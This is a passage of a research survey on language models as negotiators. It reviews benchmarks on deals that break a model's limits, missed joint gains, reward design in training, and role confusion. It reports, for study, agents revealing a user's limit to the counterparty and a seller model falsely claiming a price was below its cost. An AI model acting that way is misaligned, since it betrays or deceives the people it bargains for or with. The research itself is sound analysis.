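Scoreable Games measures a similar mistake at an earlier stage, when a model proposes a deal. Abdelnabi and colleagues call a proposal a "wrong deal" if it gives the party proposing it less than that party's minimum score. In their 2023 and 2024 tests, 19% to 27% of GPT-3.5's proposals were wrong deals, depending on the prompt, compared with 0% to 3.6% of GPT-4's. Among the other models, the rate ranged from 4% for Llama 3 70B to 16% for Llama 2 13B.

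Abdelnabi and colleagues treat these proposals mainly as arithmetic errors. To evaluate a deal, a party must add up its scores for five issues and compare the sum with its minimum, whereas a buyer in AmazonHistoryPrice only has to compare two prices. A wrong proposal is also less harmful than a bad purchase, because it has no effect unless the company includes it in the final deal.

Avoiding wrong proposals was not enough to do well. Under one prompt, GPT-4 made no wrong proposals, but only 15% of its games ended in a successful deal. Under the best prompt, 1.4% of its proposals were wrong and 81% of its games succeeded. The first prompt asked each party to list several candidate deals before choosing one, and GPT-4 then tended to choose deals that scored well for itself.

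A final deal has to satisfy only five of the six parties, so a successful game can still leave one party worse off than with no deal. With the best prompt, 33% of GPT-4's games ended in a deal that satisfied all six parties. Another 48% ended in a deal that passed but left one party below its minimum.

### Models that mostly kept to their limits

*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), an early study with better results, had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain over one item, with each side knowing only its own limit. In the vast majority of cases, the models traded when a worthwhile deal existed and did not trade otherwise. When a deal was possible, they reached one about 92% of the time, at prices that differed from the midpoint between the two limits by about 8.7% of the gap between them. If the seller's limit were $40 and the buyer's $60, the price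 would be about $1.74 away from $50.

With earlier versions of the prompt, the models compromised on their limits and sometimes treated the lowest acceptable price as a target. Deng and colleagues then added repeated instructions that the limit was absolute, and that a model should end the conversation rather than accept a price even slightly beyond it. On every turn, the model also had to state the latest offer and its own limit and compare them. After these changes, the problem became very rare.

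Deng and colleagues call their prompting "very light", but it did much more to enforce the limit than the AmazonHistoryPrice prompt, which stated the rule once. The difference in prompts may therefore explain much of the difference between the two results, but the studies also used different models, so we can't tell how much from these results.

Deng and colleagues point out that 92% exceeds a theoretical upper limit of about 74% from related models of bargaining with private information. The comparison is loose because the 74% is a limit on the share of possible gains that any scheme can guarantee for every distribution of values. Some distributions allow a higher share, such as the 84% that the best rules secured in the Myerson and Satterthwaite example described earlier. The language models may also have given up some advantage by settling near the midpoint instead of pressing for more.

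In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues told each side the other's limit. Economic theory then predicts how they will split the surplus, based on how patient each side is. The seller's share stayed roughly constant as the cost changed, as the theory predicts. When the researchers told an agent that it was busy and wanted to close quickly, it got worse prices.

### Rare violations in a tournament of newer models

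Bergemann and colleagues provide much better counts for newer models. In a tournament reported in April 2026, they tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself. The 25 pairings each negotiated over the same 600 products from CraigslistBargain and AmazonHistoryPrice, for a total of 15,000 negotiations.

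The seller named a price first, and the two sides had ten rounds to agree. The prompt forbade deals at a loss and told the model to follow four steps before acting: identify the offer, recall its limit, calculate its gain and decide. It also advised the model on bargaining, including when to walk away.

In the 10,000 negotiations where a worthwhile deal was possible, buyers broke their limits 21 times and sellers 19 times. In the 5,000 where none was possible, buyers did so 8 times and sellers 55 times. At most 63 of those 5,000 negotiations, or about 1.3%, could have ended in a deal.

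These figures give little support to the claim that models "frequently" accept dominated offers, if that means deals worse than no deal. The models broke their limits 103 times in 30,000 opportunities, counting both sides of every negotiation. They did far better than the early-2024 models in AmazonHistoryPrice, but their prompts were also much more explicit, which may explain part of the difference.

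Bergemann and colleagues see a weakness in the seller's role, because sellers broke their limits more often than buyers when no worthwhile deal was possible. A breakdown by opponent suggests a different explanation. The counts in this table were calculated from their percentages.

| Seller | Sales below cost to o3, out of 200 negotiations | Sales below cost to the other four buyers, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
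| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 5 |
| o3 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 55 sales below cost, 50 were to o3, which conceded more slowly than any other buyer. GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini models never sold below cost to any other buyer. In the 4,000 negotiations with buyers other than o3, sellers broke their limits 5 times and buyers 7 times, so the difference between the roles is almost entirely due to o3. A test against a weaker buyer would have shown no sales below cost by GPT-4.1, although it made such sales in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3.

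### Why two kinds of training pulled in opposite directions

Bergemann and colleagues also tried to train smaller models to negotiate. They trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, each model learned to imitate negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. In the second, reinforcement learning, it negotiated with GPT-4.1 and received a reward for each result. The researchers then tested the models against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which was not used in training.

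The smaller model sold below cost less often after supervised fine-tuning, but more often again after reinforcement learning. In 400 negotiations with o3-mini where no zone of agreement existed, it sold below cost 16 times before training, once after supervised fine-tuning and 26 times after reinforcement learning. Against GPT-4.1, the counts were 16, 2 and 16. The larger model sold below cost at most once in 400 negotiations at any stage.

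The two stages also had opposite effects on deal rates and prices. As a seller against GPT-4.1, the larger model at first made a deal in 97% of the negotiations where one was possible and won 39% of the surplus in those deals. After supervised fine-tuning, it won 58% of the surplus but made a deal only 49% of the time. Reinforcement learning then lowered its share of the surplus to 40% and raised its deal rate to 99%, both close to their starting values.

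Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. The model could earn up to half a point each for writing commands correctly, issuing commands that ran without errors and making consistent offers. It also earned its share of the surplus, from 0 to 1. This share counted as zero both when the model walked away and when it made a deal at a loss. A seller with a cost of 60, facing a buyer who would pay at most 40, therefore got the same reward for selling at 38 as for correctly refusing to sell.

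The consistency check did not correct this because it did not compare the price with the model's limit. It penalised a model for accepting or proposing terms worse than an offer it had already refused, so a seller that steadily lowered its price to below cost could get full marks. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning taught the models to hold out for good terms, while reinforcement learning taught them to close the deal.

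This explains why the training did little to prevent sales below cost, but it doesn't fully explain the loss of surplus. The reward also favoured a larger share, so holding out was worthwhile if it did not cost too many deals. Multiplying the deal rate by the average share gives the share of the possible surplus that a model won when failed talks count as zero. These are approximate results against GPT-4.1, the opponent used in training:

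| Model and role | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, buyer | 16% | 35% | 14% |
| 8 billion, seller | 26% | 43% | 25% |
| 14 billion, buyer | 23% | 32% | 21% |
| 14 billion, seller | 38% | 29% | 40% |

Reinforcement learning improved on the first stage's result only in the last row. In the other three rows, it reduced the part of the reward that depended on surplus. The smaller model even made fewer deals as a buyer after reinforcement learning, falling from 86% to 70%. A preference for closing deals cannot explain that drop, so something other than the reward may also have gone wrong in the second stage.

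### A penalty for selling at a loss

Bergemann and colleagues recommend an explicit penalty for deals beyond a model's limit. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, from July 2026, describes training with such a penalty, though in a different game. One seller talks privately with three buyers and can send at most seven messages in total and three to any one buyer. The buyers open at 25% to 30% of the list price, usually far below the seller's cost. A program blocks any bid above a buyer's budget, so the test of individual rationality applies only to the seller.

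The seller's reward for a deal is its profit divided by the gap between its cost and the list price, capped at 1. It gets 0 for no deal and −1 for proposing or accepting a price below cost, making a formatting error, or messaging a buyer who has already left. Walking away is therefore better than selling at a loss, which was not true of the reward that Bergemann and colleagues used.

The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in this way and then ran two negotiations on each of the 128 test products. The model proposed or accepted a price below cost in 14.8% of the negotiations before training and in none afterwards. The researchers also tested the sellers in a changed market with five buyers, a wider range of budgets and no control over the buyers' opening bids.

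| Seller | Below-cost rate, three buyers | Below-cost rate, changed market |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B (July 2025 version), trained | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B (July 2025 version), untrained | 14.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6, reasoning | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6, no reasoning | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 3.1% | 0.8% |
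| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-30B (original version), reasoning | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B (original version), no reasoning | 38.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.9% | 16.4% |

The rates are not directly comparable with those from the tournament, because they include proposals that no buyer accepted. But the mistake had not disappeared by 2026. Two untrained models made it in more than a third of their negotiations with three buyers, while GPT-5.1 almost never did. In the three-buyer market, all four models tested with and without step-by-step reasoning made it less often with reasoning. The difference was small for DeepSeek-V3.1 but very large for the original Qwen3-30B.

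The trained model learned to avoid prices below its cost before it learned to bargain well. Over the first 12 of its 72 training steps, the rate of below-cost prices fell from about 25% to about 0.5%, while its profit per deal hardly changed. Profits began to rise quickly only after about step 30. One would expect this order if the penalty was responsible for the drop in below-cost prices, but the researchers did not train a model without the penalty for comparison.

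The model avoided losses while also agreeing to more deals. With three buyers, its deal rate rose from 35.5% before training to 82.8% after. In the changed market, it closed fewer deals than GPT-5.1 with high reasoning (71% against 95%) but earned more overall. It captured an average of 54% of the gap between cost and list price, compared with 40% for GPT-5.1, with failed talks counted as zero.

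## Worse counteroffers and missed joint gains

A model can respect its reservation price in every deal and still bargain badly. As a buyer, it may offer more than the seller has asked for, which is its own mistake. It may also agree to a deal when different terms would have left both sides better off, though it is then harder to say which side, if either, went wrong.

### Offering more than the asking price

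In early 2024, Bianchi and colleagues used the NegotiationArena price game to test how often GPT-4, as a buyer, would bid more than the seller's asking price. The seller's cost was between 20 and 40. An ordinary buyer valued the object at between 60 and 80, while an "over-valued" buyer valued it at roughly ten times the seller's cost. The over-valued buyer gains a lot at any price the seller is likely to name, so it should accept the first offer or bid lower. In 100 trials, it bid above the seller's first price 41% of the time, compared with 11% for the ordinary buyer. Telling it to be self-interested made no significant difference.

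Suppose the seller's cost is 30, the buyer's value is 300 and the seller asks for 50. The buyer would gain 250 by accepting, but only 240 if it bid 60 and the seller agreed. Its share of the surplus would fall only from 93% to 89%, so this mistake would barely lower its score on a benchmark that measures shares of surplus.

Bianchi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 believes it has to meet the other side in the middle for a negotiation to succeed. Later in a game, its offers did tend to split the difference between the last two prices. But when the buyer makes its first bid, there is only one earlier price. The other end of the range is probably the buyer's own valuation, and halfway between 50 and 300 is 175.

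This explanation fits the direction of the result but not its size. If ordinary buyers with a value of 70 split the difference with an asking price of 50, they would also overbid, at 60, but they rarely do. GPT-4 may instead have taken a high willingness to pay as a sign that a high price was fair. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, reran NegotiationArena's games with six models available in late 2025. In one experiment, they widened the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's value from 10 to 90. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet on both sides, the seller gained more until the gap reached about 50, and the buyer gained more after that. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the change came at about 65. So these buyers did not give away the extra value in proportion to the gap. But the results are average payoffs, which do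 not show how often a buyer bid above the asking price, and even the widest gap was much smaller than the over-valued buyer's.

Newer models sometimes bid erratically in another way, by lowering their own bids. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes a negotiation in which GPT-4o-mini, as the buyer, offered $480, dropped to $475 and $450, and then returned to $480 before agreeing. Lowering a bid makes the buyer's earlier offers less credible. The paper reports this behaviour mainly in smaller models.

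### Giving ten units for three

In NegotiationArena's resource exchange game, GPT-4 often offered 10 units of X for 3 of Y and explained that it wanted to "diversify" its portfolio. That trade would leave a player who started with 25 X and 5 Y with 23 units in total instead of 30. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that such trades explain why GPT-4, as the second player, won more often than Claude 2.1 but had a lower average payoff (1.38 against 2.45).

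The prompt told each player only to maximise its total resources, so GPT-4's reasoning may be defensible. People usually value the first few units of something more than the twentieth, so a player with plenty of X might sensibly pay several X for one Y. Whether paying 10 X for 3 Y is sensible depends on how much a balance between the two is worth. If X and Y are useful only in pairs, the trade raises the number of pairs from 5 to 8. If the value of a holding is the product of the two amounts, a common textbook way to reward balance, the trade lowers it slightly, from 125 to 120. The trade loses 7 units if the goal is a simple count of resources, which is the plainest reading of the prompt.

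Because the goal is vague, these trades are weak evidence of irrationality, although they lose points under the benchmark's scoring. The vagueness does not explain an error GPT-4 made in a private note, where it calculated that a proposal would leave it with 11 X and 18 Y, a total of 29, and called this an improvement on its starting 30. The model had chosen to count total items and still got the comparison wrong. Ríos and colleagues kept the same goal in their newer tests and scored the change in each player's number of items, so the ambiguity remains.

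### Joint gains in LAMEN

Davidson and colleagues report two payoff scores, both from 0 to 1. U counts failed talks as zero, and U* leaves them out. For example, in self-play on a single issue where both sides wanted the same thing, GPT-4 made a deal 58% of the time and its U* was 0.99, so its U was 0.57. U* is the better measure of missed joint gains because U also falls when the two sides fail to agree.

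The table gives U* for the six models, all from 2023, in self-play.

| Model | One issue, same interests | One issue with the same interests, one with opposed interests | Two opposed issues, weighted differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| chat-bison | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| command-light | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| command | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
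| Claude 2 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The first column covers issues such as the length of the lease, where the landlord and the tenant both score most for 36 months. A perfect score in this column is 1. Claude 2's average of 0.61 is about what each side would get from a 24-month lease.

This should be the easiest joint gain to find, because neither side has to guess what the other wants. A landlord who asks for 36 months is offering the term the tenant most wants. If they settle on 24 months, both have proposed or accepted a shorter lease than they wanted, which is close to an individual error by each side.

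The results still depended on the partner. When the models played against one another, GPT-4's U* on these issues fell from 0.99 to 0.87, and Claude 2's rose from 0.61 to 0.78. Both sides get the same score from a given lease length, so GPT-4 did not lose these points to tougher bargaining. Its partners settled too early, and both sides scored lower.

In the second column, the best possible average is 0.75 if the two issues count equally, because the sides split a fixed amount on the opposed issue. GPT-4 came close to this, but Claude 2 again missed much of the joint gain.

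The third column tests whether models can trade one issue for another. Suppose the landlord and the tenant negotiate over the rent, from $500 to $1,500, and the number of days a year the tenant may sublet, from 0 to 10. The landlord wants a high rent and little subletting, and the tenant wants the reverse. The landlord's score is 70% rent and 30% subletting, and the tenant's is 30% rent and 70% subletting.

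| Deal | Landlord's score | Tenant's score |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 and 5 days | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 5 | 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 5 = 5 |
| $1,500 and 10 days | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

Meeting in the middle on both issues gives each side 5 points out of 10, or a U* of 0.5. But each side gains 0.4 points for every extra $100 of rent traded for one more day of subletting, so after five such trades each has 7 points. The compromise therefore gives each side 2 points less than it could have had, even though it looks fair and both would accept it.

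Apart from command-light, which scored 0.45, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.56, which suggests that they rarely found such trades. In this example, a U* of 0.55 would mean achieving a quarter of the possible improvement. The highest possible score depends on the weights, and ranges from 0.5 when both sides have the same priorities to 1 when each side cares about only one issue and those issues differ. GPT-4's score is also very uncertain, because it made a deal in only 5% of these games.

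Neither side can find such a trade by asking for its own favourite terms, as it could with a shared interest. These scores therefore show a joint loss but do not identify a mistake by either side.

### Shared interests in a newer test

*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of the same skills. Models from two families held 160 negotiations over a job offer or a supply contract. Each negotiation covered five issues with five options each, giving 3,125 possible deals. Both sides wanted the same option on one issue, and they could both gain by trading concessions on two others.

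The models reached agreement 96.2% of the time, in about six turns, but only one of their 154 deals (0.7%) was Pareto optimal. They missed the best option on the shared issue in 76.6% of deals, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the joint value available.

Pareto optimality is a strict standard when there are so many possible deals, because a deal fails if even one option is slightly wrong. Li and colleagues therefore compared the models with a random choice among the deals that both sides would accept. A random deal was Pareto optimal 1.1% of the time, missed the best shared option 75.2% of the time and lost 24.1% of the joint value. The models lost slightly less joint value than this, but they were no better than chance at finding the best shared option.

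Li and colleagues' result shows that models can reach deals often and still miss large joint gains. The figures aren't evidence that newer models are worse than GPT-4 was in LAMEN, because Li and colleagues used more issues and counted only the exact best option as a success, while U* gives partial credit.

Dishonesty explains little of the loss. Models instructed to describe their priorities truthfully lost 19.5% of the joint value, compared with 21.6% when they were free to mislead. Poor understanding of the other side is a more likely cause. When asked afterwards, models correctly named their partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and recognised the shared issue only 36.9% of the time.

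The models also tended to assume that the other side's priorities were like their own. Li and colleagues gave the same transcript to a model acting as an outside analyst and changed only the analyst's payoff table. The analyst identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its table matched the negotiator's priorities, but only 51.6% of the time when its table reversed them.

Other results vary with the game and with how strict its standard for a deal is. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) measured how often deals came within a small margin of the Pareto frontier, the set of deals where no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Across 160 buyer-seller tasks, a Claude model came within that margin 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5%. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), several pairs of models reached contracts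 on or close to the exact frontier in settings without randomness. These results are averages of only three runs each, but they show that models can find efficient deals in some games.

### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hidden preferences are the only obstacle, in which case telling a model what its opponent wants should solve the problem. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B played both sides of a car sale. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and each side had its own private weights for them.

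Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities, with instructions to treat whatever the other side badly needed as leverage and never give it away for free. Deals were scored from 0, the value of walking away, to 1, a side's ideal contract. The walk-away value was set at a side's worst possible contract, so this test cannot reveal deals worse than no deal.

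| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did slightly worse. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss of 0.044 is less than twice its standard error. It is therefore safe to conclude that the information failed to help the seller, but not that it did harm. In a repetition with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost only 0.016, which supports this reading.

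The information did appear in the models' private reasoning. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract each negotiator's beliefs about its opponent from this reasoning. By the middle of a negotiation, more than about 70% of an informed model's stated beliefs were correct. Much of this accuracy came from repeating a list in the prompt, so it does not contradict the poor guesses that Li and colleagues found. Models without the list did better than chance, but clearly worse than those with it.

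The problem lay in how the models used their beliefs. For each new offer, the researchers checked whether it moved towards something the model thought its opponent wanted, and whether it improved the terms that mattered most to the model. A good trade does both. When Qwen3 made a concession, its gain on its own priorities was usually close to zero or negative. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

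Sellers conceded especially often. When the two sides preferred different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers did not make up for this with a higher price. When the seller gave way on the car model or interior, the average final price was within $1,000 of the average when the buyer gave way. This is better evidence of an individual weakness than a low joint score is, because it shows one side repeatedly conceding without compensation.

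Cosentino and colleagues then tried to remedy this by having both models fill in a plan before each offer. The plan named something to concede, something to demand in return and the complete trade. This made single offers look more sensible, but the two sides' offers often did not fit together. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment if the seller would pay $7,000 for the buyer's old car. The seller replied by offering accessories if the buyer would accept $5,000 for the car. Each proposal was a reasonable exchange, but the seller's lower price for the car removed the gain the buyer had asked for.

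The researchers measured joint losses as each deal's distance from the nearest Pareto-optimal contract. Giving both sides the list reduced the average distance from 0.084 to 0.053 with Qwen3 and from 0.109 to 0.074 with DeepSeek-R1. Hidden preferences therefore seem to account for about a third of the distance, and the rest remained even when the models knew each other's priorities.

Adding the plan made no clear difference. With informed models, the distance went from 0.053 to 0.058 for Qwen3 and from 0.074 to 0.066 for DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3 ended 20% of negotiations without a deal when it had the plan, compared with 13% when it didn't. That increase may be chance, since two runs of the same condition, with neither the list nor the plan, ended without a deal 13% and 5% of the time.

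### Comparing deals with a computed benchmark

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) used a supply contract for which they could calculate how rational negotiators would behave. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller knows only that high and low demand are equally likely. The buyer and seller have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

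The quantity determines the joint profit, and the payment only divides it between the two sides. By the study's formulas, the best order is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. An order of 60 loses about $366 of joint profit in either case, which is 17% of the total when demand is high and 38% when it is low. A deal with the wrong quantity is Pareto-dominated, because both sides could earn more with a better quantity and a suitable payment. When the seller moved first, the models proposed 60.5 units on average, about midway between the two best orders.

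The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side acts in its own best interest given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other's offers. Each of nine models played 240 games against a copy of itself. The strongest group was GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, and the weakest was GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B.

| Negotiators | Deal rate | Rounds | Efficiency | Discounted efficiency | Loss-making contracts |
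|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Middle group | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Computed benchmark | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | none |

Efficiency is the joint profit the two sides realised as a share of the largest possible joint profit, with failed talks counted as zero. The strongest models reached 98.9%. This is much better than in the tests of Li and Cosentino, but the task was also simpler, since only the quantity affected the joint profit and the prompt gave both sides the profit formulas.

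Discounted efficiency also penalizes delay. The prompt gave each side a discount factor, and its profit was multiplied by that factor for every extra round. At a factor of 0.9, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first. By this measure, all three groups lost about a third of the possible profit because they took longer than the benchmark. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, since a round between two models takes seconds and may cost a company nothing.

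Delay can benefit one side. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it held out longer and earned more per contract ($931 compared with $680) than GPT-5-mini did when the roles were reversed. Extra rounds reduce the two sides' combined gains when time is valuable, but they are not necessarily a mistake by the seller.

Across all nine models, efficiency was 4.6 percentage points below the maximum. Poor terms in otherwise acceptable contracts accounted for 2.9 points, failed talks for 1.1 and loss-making contracts for 0.6. Most of the shortfall was therefore a joint loss, but the loss-making contracts were individual errors, because the prompt told both sides to reject any deal with a negative expected profit. The only two models without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, ended 36.2% and 20.0% of their games in such a contract. In 79% of these cases, the buyer paid more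 than it could expect to earn from the goods. A buyer's expected earnings are harder to check than a seller's costs because they depend on uncertain demand.

Liang and Xu also report the buyer's share of the joint profit, which averaged 40% for copies of OpenAI's models, 50% for copies of Google's and 70% for copies of Alibaba's. A low share doesn't reduce the joint profit, because the seller gets the rest.

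The models also divided the profit more evenly than rational negotiators would have in equilibrium. When the buyer was patient and the seller impatient, the buyer got 71% instead of about 91%. When the seller was the patient one, the buyer got 40% instead of about 13%. The patient side did not use its full advantage, but this was not necessarily a mistake, because the equilibrium strategy is best against an opponent that also follows it, and these opponents did not.

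Games between different models make it easier to tell which model's weakness is responsible for a poor result. As a seller against the other two strongest models, Qwen3-Max kept 27% of the profit, compared with 43% for GPT-5.2 and 48% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its weakness also reduced the joint profit. Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2 realised 91.9% of the possible joint profit when Qwen3-Max was the seller and about 98% when GPT-5.2 was.

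## Goals and rules that shift during the game

Some models lose track of what they are bargaining for. They offer terms worse than those they have just noted as acceptable, misread their goal or begin to speak for the other side. Others behave differently in two versions of a game even though the same strategy earns the most in both. Some of these changes show that the model has no consistent goal, but others could come from a consistent preference that the researchers did not give it.

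### Comparing offers with private notes

Davidson and colleagues built two consistency checks into LAMEN in January 2024. An offer is internally faithful if it is no worse for the model than the terms the model listed as acceptable in its private notes. It is externally faithful if it gives the other side no more than the minimum the model predicted that side would accept.

Suppose the landlord notes that a rent of $1,000 is acceptable and predicts that the tenant would pay $1,200. Asking for $900 fails both checks. Asking for $1,100 passes the internal check but fails the external one, because the landlord expects that the tenant would pay $100 more. Asking for $1,300 passes both, even though the landlord expects the tenant to refuse.

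The scores run from 0 to 1, and a model whose offers always pass gets 1. All six models date from 2023.

| Model | Internal, self-play | External, self-play | Internal, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| command | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| command-light | 0.84 | 0.78 | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| chat-bison | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

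In self-play, between 9% and 21% of offers undercut the model's own note. Chat-bison and Claude 2 were more consistent against other models than in self-play, while GPT-4 was slightly less consistent.

A failed internal check is fairly likely to be a slip, because the model writes its note and its message in the same turn, with the note still in its prompt, and no new offer arrives in between to change its mind. It may still reconsider while writing the message. The note may also record a target rather than a limit, since the prompt's wording is "an acceptable offer" and not the worst terms the model would take. In that case, a landlord that writes down $1,000 and then asks for $900 has made a concession without breaking a limit.

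A model may also be giving up ground on one issue to gain on another. For example, a model playing a landlord might note that $1,000 in rent and five days of subletting are acceptable, then offer $900 with no subletting. This package may be better for the landlord overall, but a check made issue by issue counts the lower rent as a failure.

Ordinary bluffing does not lower either score, because a bluffer asks for more than it would accept. Only a less common bluff could fail the internal check. For example, offers in LAMEN are not binding, so a landlord could propose a rent below what it would accept to see how the tenant reacts.

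The external check can penalise sensible caution. In the rental game, a rent of $1,200 is worth 7 points to the landlord and $1,100 is worth 6. If the landlord thinks the tenant has an 80% chance of accepting $1,200 and a 95% chance of accepting $1,100, and a refusal would end the talks, asking for $1,100 is worth slightly more on average (5.7 points against 5.6). The check can still penalise that request because it gives the tenant more than the landlord's best guess requires.

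Both checks can miss a goal that drifts over a whole negotiation. Davidson and colleagues did not show the models their earlier notes when writing new ones, because hiding them gave the highest deal rate in trials. A landlord could lower both the price in its notes and the price it asks for from $1,200 to $1,000 to $800, and still score a perfect 1. The scores also contain some measurement error, since GPT-3.5 extracted the offers from the public messages.

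High faithfulness scores did not go with good negotiation results. GPT-4 was the most faithful model overall but had one of the lowest deal rates in self-play, while GPT-3.5 was the strongest negotiator against other models.

### Limits, bluffs and slips in newer models

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents that bargain for a user who has set a limit. Depending on the model, the agent broke the limit in 1% to 26% of episodes and revealed it to the other side in 2% to 80%. Of the 17 models, 16 revealed the limit more often than they broke it. A buyer that reveals a $60 limit can end up paying the full $60 without breaking it, so a test that checks only for broken limits will miss this failure.

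Cosentino and colleagues report the closest newer result on external faithfulness. In their study, models identified the other side's priorities but made poor use of them when choosing offers. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what each side valued. Knowing what the other side would accept is therefore a different skill from acting on that knowledge. The external score mixes the two because it compares an offer with a prediction that may be wrong.

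In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a seller with a cost of 22.4 contradicted its private information by telling the buyer that 25 was below its cost. All three of the buyer's offers had been above 22.4. In its private reasoning, the buyer then cited the claim and the seller's counteroffers of 45 and 34 as evidence about the seller's position. The false claim may well have helped the seller, so scoring it as a loss of consistency would be odd. In the same study, a Claude Sonnet model contradicted its private information in a way that could only hurt it. It knew its own value or cost but tried to accept offers that would have left it worse off.

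Zhu and colleagues distinguish these cases by scoring deception, accuracy of calculation and respect for the value of walking away separately. Judge models rated deception without being given the negotiator's identity. Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated very inaccurately but still got middling results, so poor arithmetic did not always lead to a poor deal.

### Mistaking the goal or the role

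In early 2024, Bianchi and colleagues found a more basic error in 20% of GPT-3.5's price games. The model mistook its production cost of 40 for its target price. A seller that aims for this price breaks even and leaves the whole surplus of 20 to the buyer. Selling at cost does not violate individual rationality, so a count of losing deals would not include this error.

In AmazonHistoryPrice, a model playing the buyer sometimes acts as if it were the seller, as Qwen-7B did in 99% of its conversations. Xia and colleagues print a conversation in which Baichuan2-13B was supposed to buy a perfume listed at $56 with a budget of $44.80. The seller's cost was $24.59. The buyer opened by welcoming the seller to its store and offering the perfume for $56. It then lowered its price to $40 "to make the sale happen", and the real seller accepted.

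The buyer had acted as a second seller, yet it still paid $4.80 less than its budget, for a normalized profit of about 0.24. Most buyers in the benchmark averaged a lower score. A buyer that confuses its role can get an acceptable price by accident, because it lowers its price to attract a customer just as a real buyer might keep its offer low to save money, but it has no reason to stay within its budget.

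A model can also change roles during a conversation. In the Apple Watch sale described earlier, Baichuan2-13B wrote its first private thought as a seller and its second as a buyer. The Llama 2 models that failed to qualify for LAMEN had similar trouble. In one excerpt, a model invented a pet fee and a security deposit as extra issues and wrote lines for both the landlord and the tenant. Smaller versions of Llama 2 did this more often.

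Other models kept their role but did not follow the rules. Claude 2 kept its private notes within LAMEN's 64-word limit only 8% of the time, though the game has no penalty for exceeding it. The model command-light proposed a rent of $1,425 and a lease of 32 months, neither of which was in the payoff tables, so neither had a payoff.

### Drifting into the partner's role

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied role confusion in newer models, such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They call it "echoing" when an agent abandons its role and begins to speak or decide like its partner. They ran more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between a customer and a seller, about cars, hotel rooms or supplies. In one, a customer's agent began to put together a package as a hotel would, and the hotel's agent accepted it.

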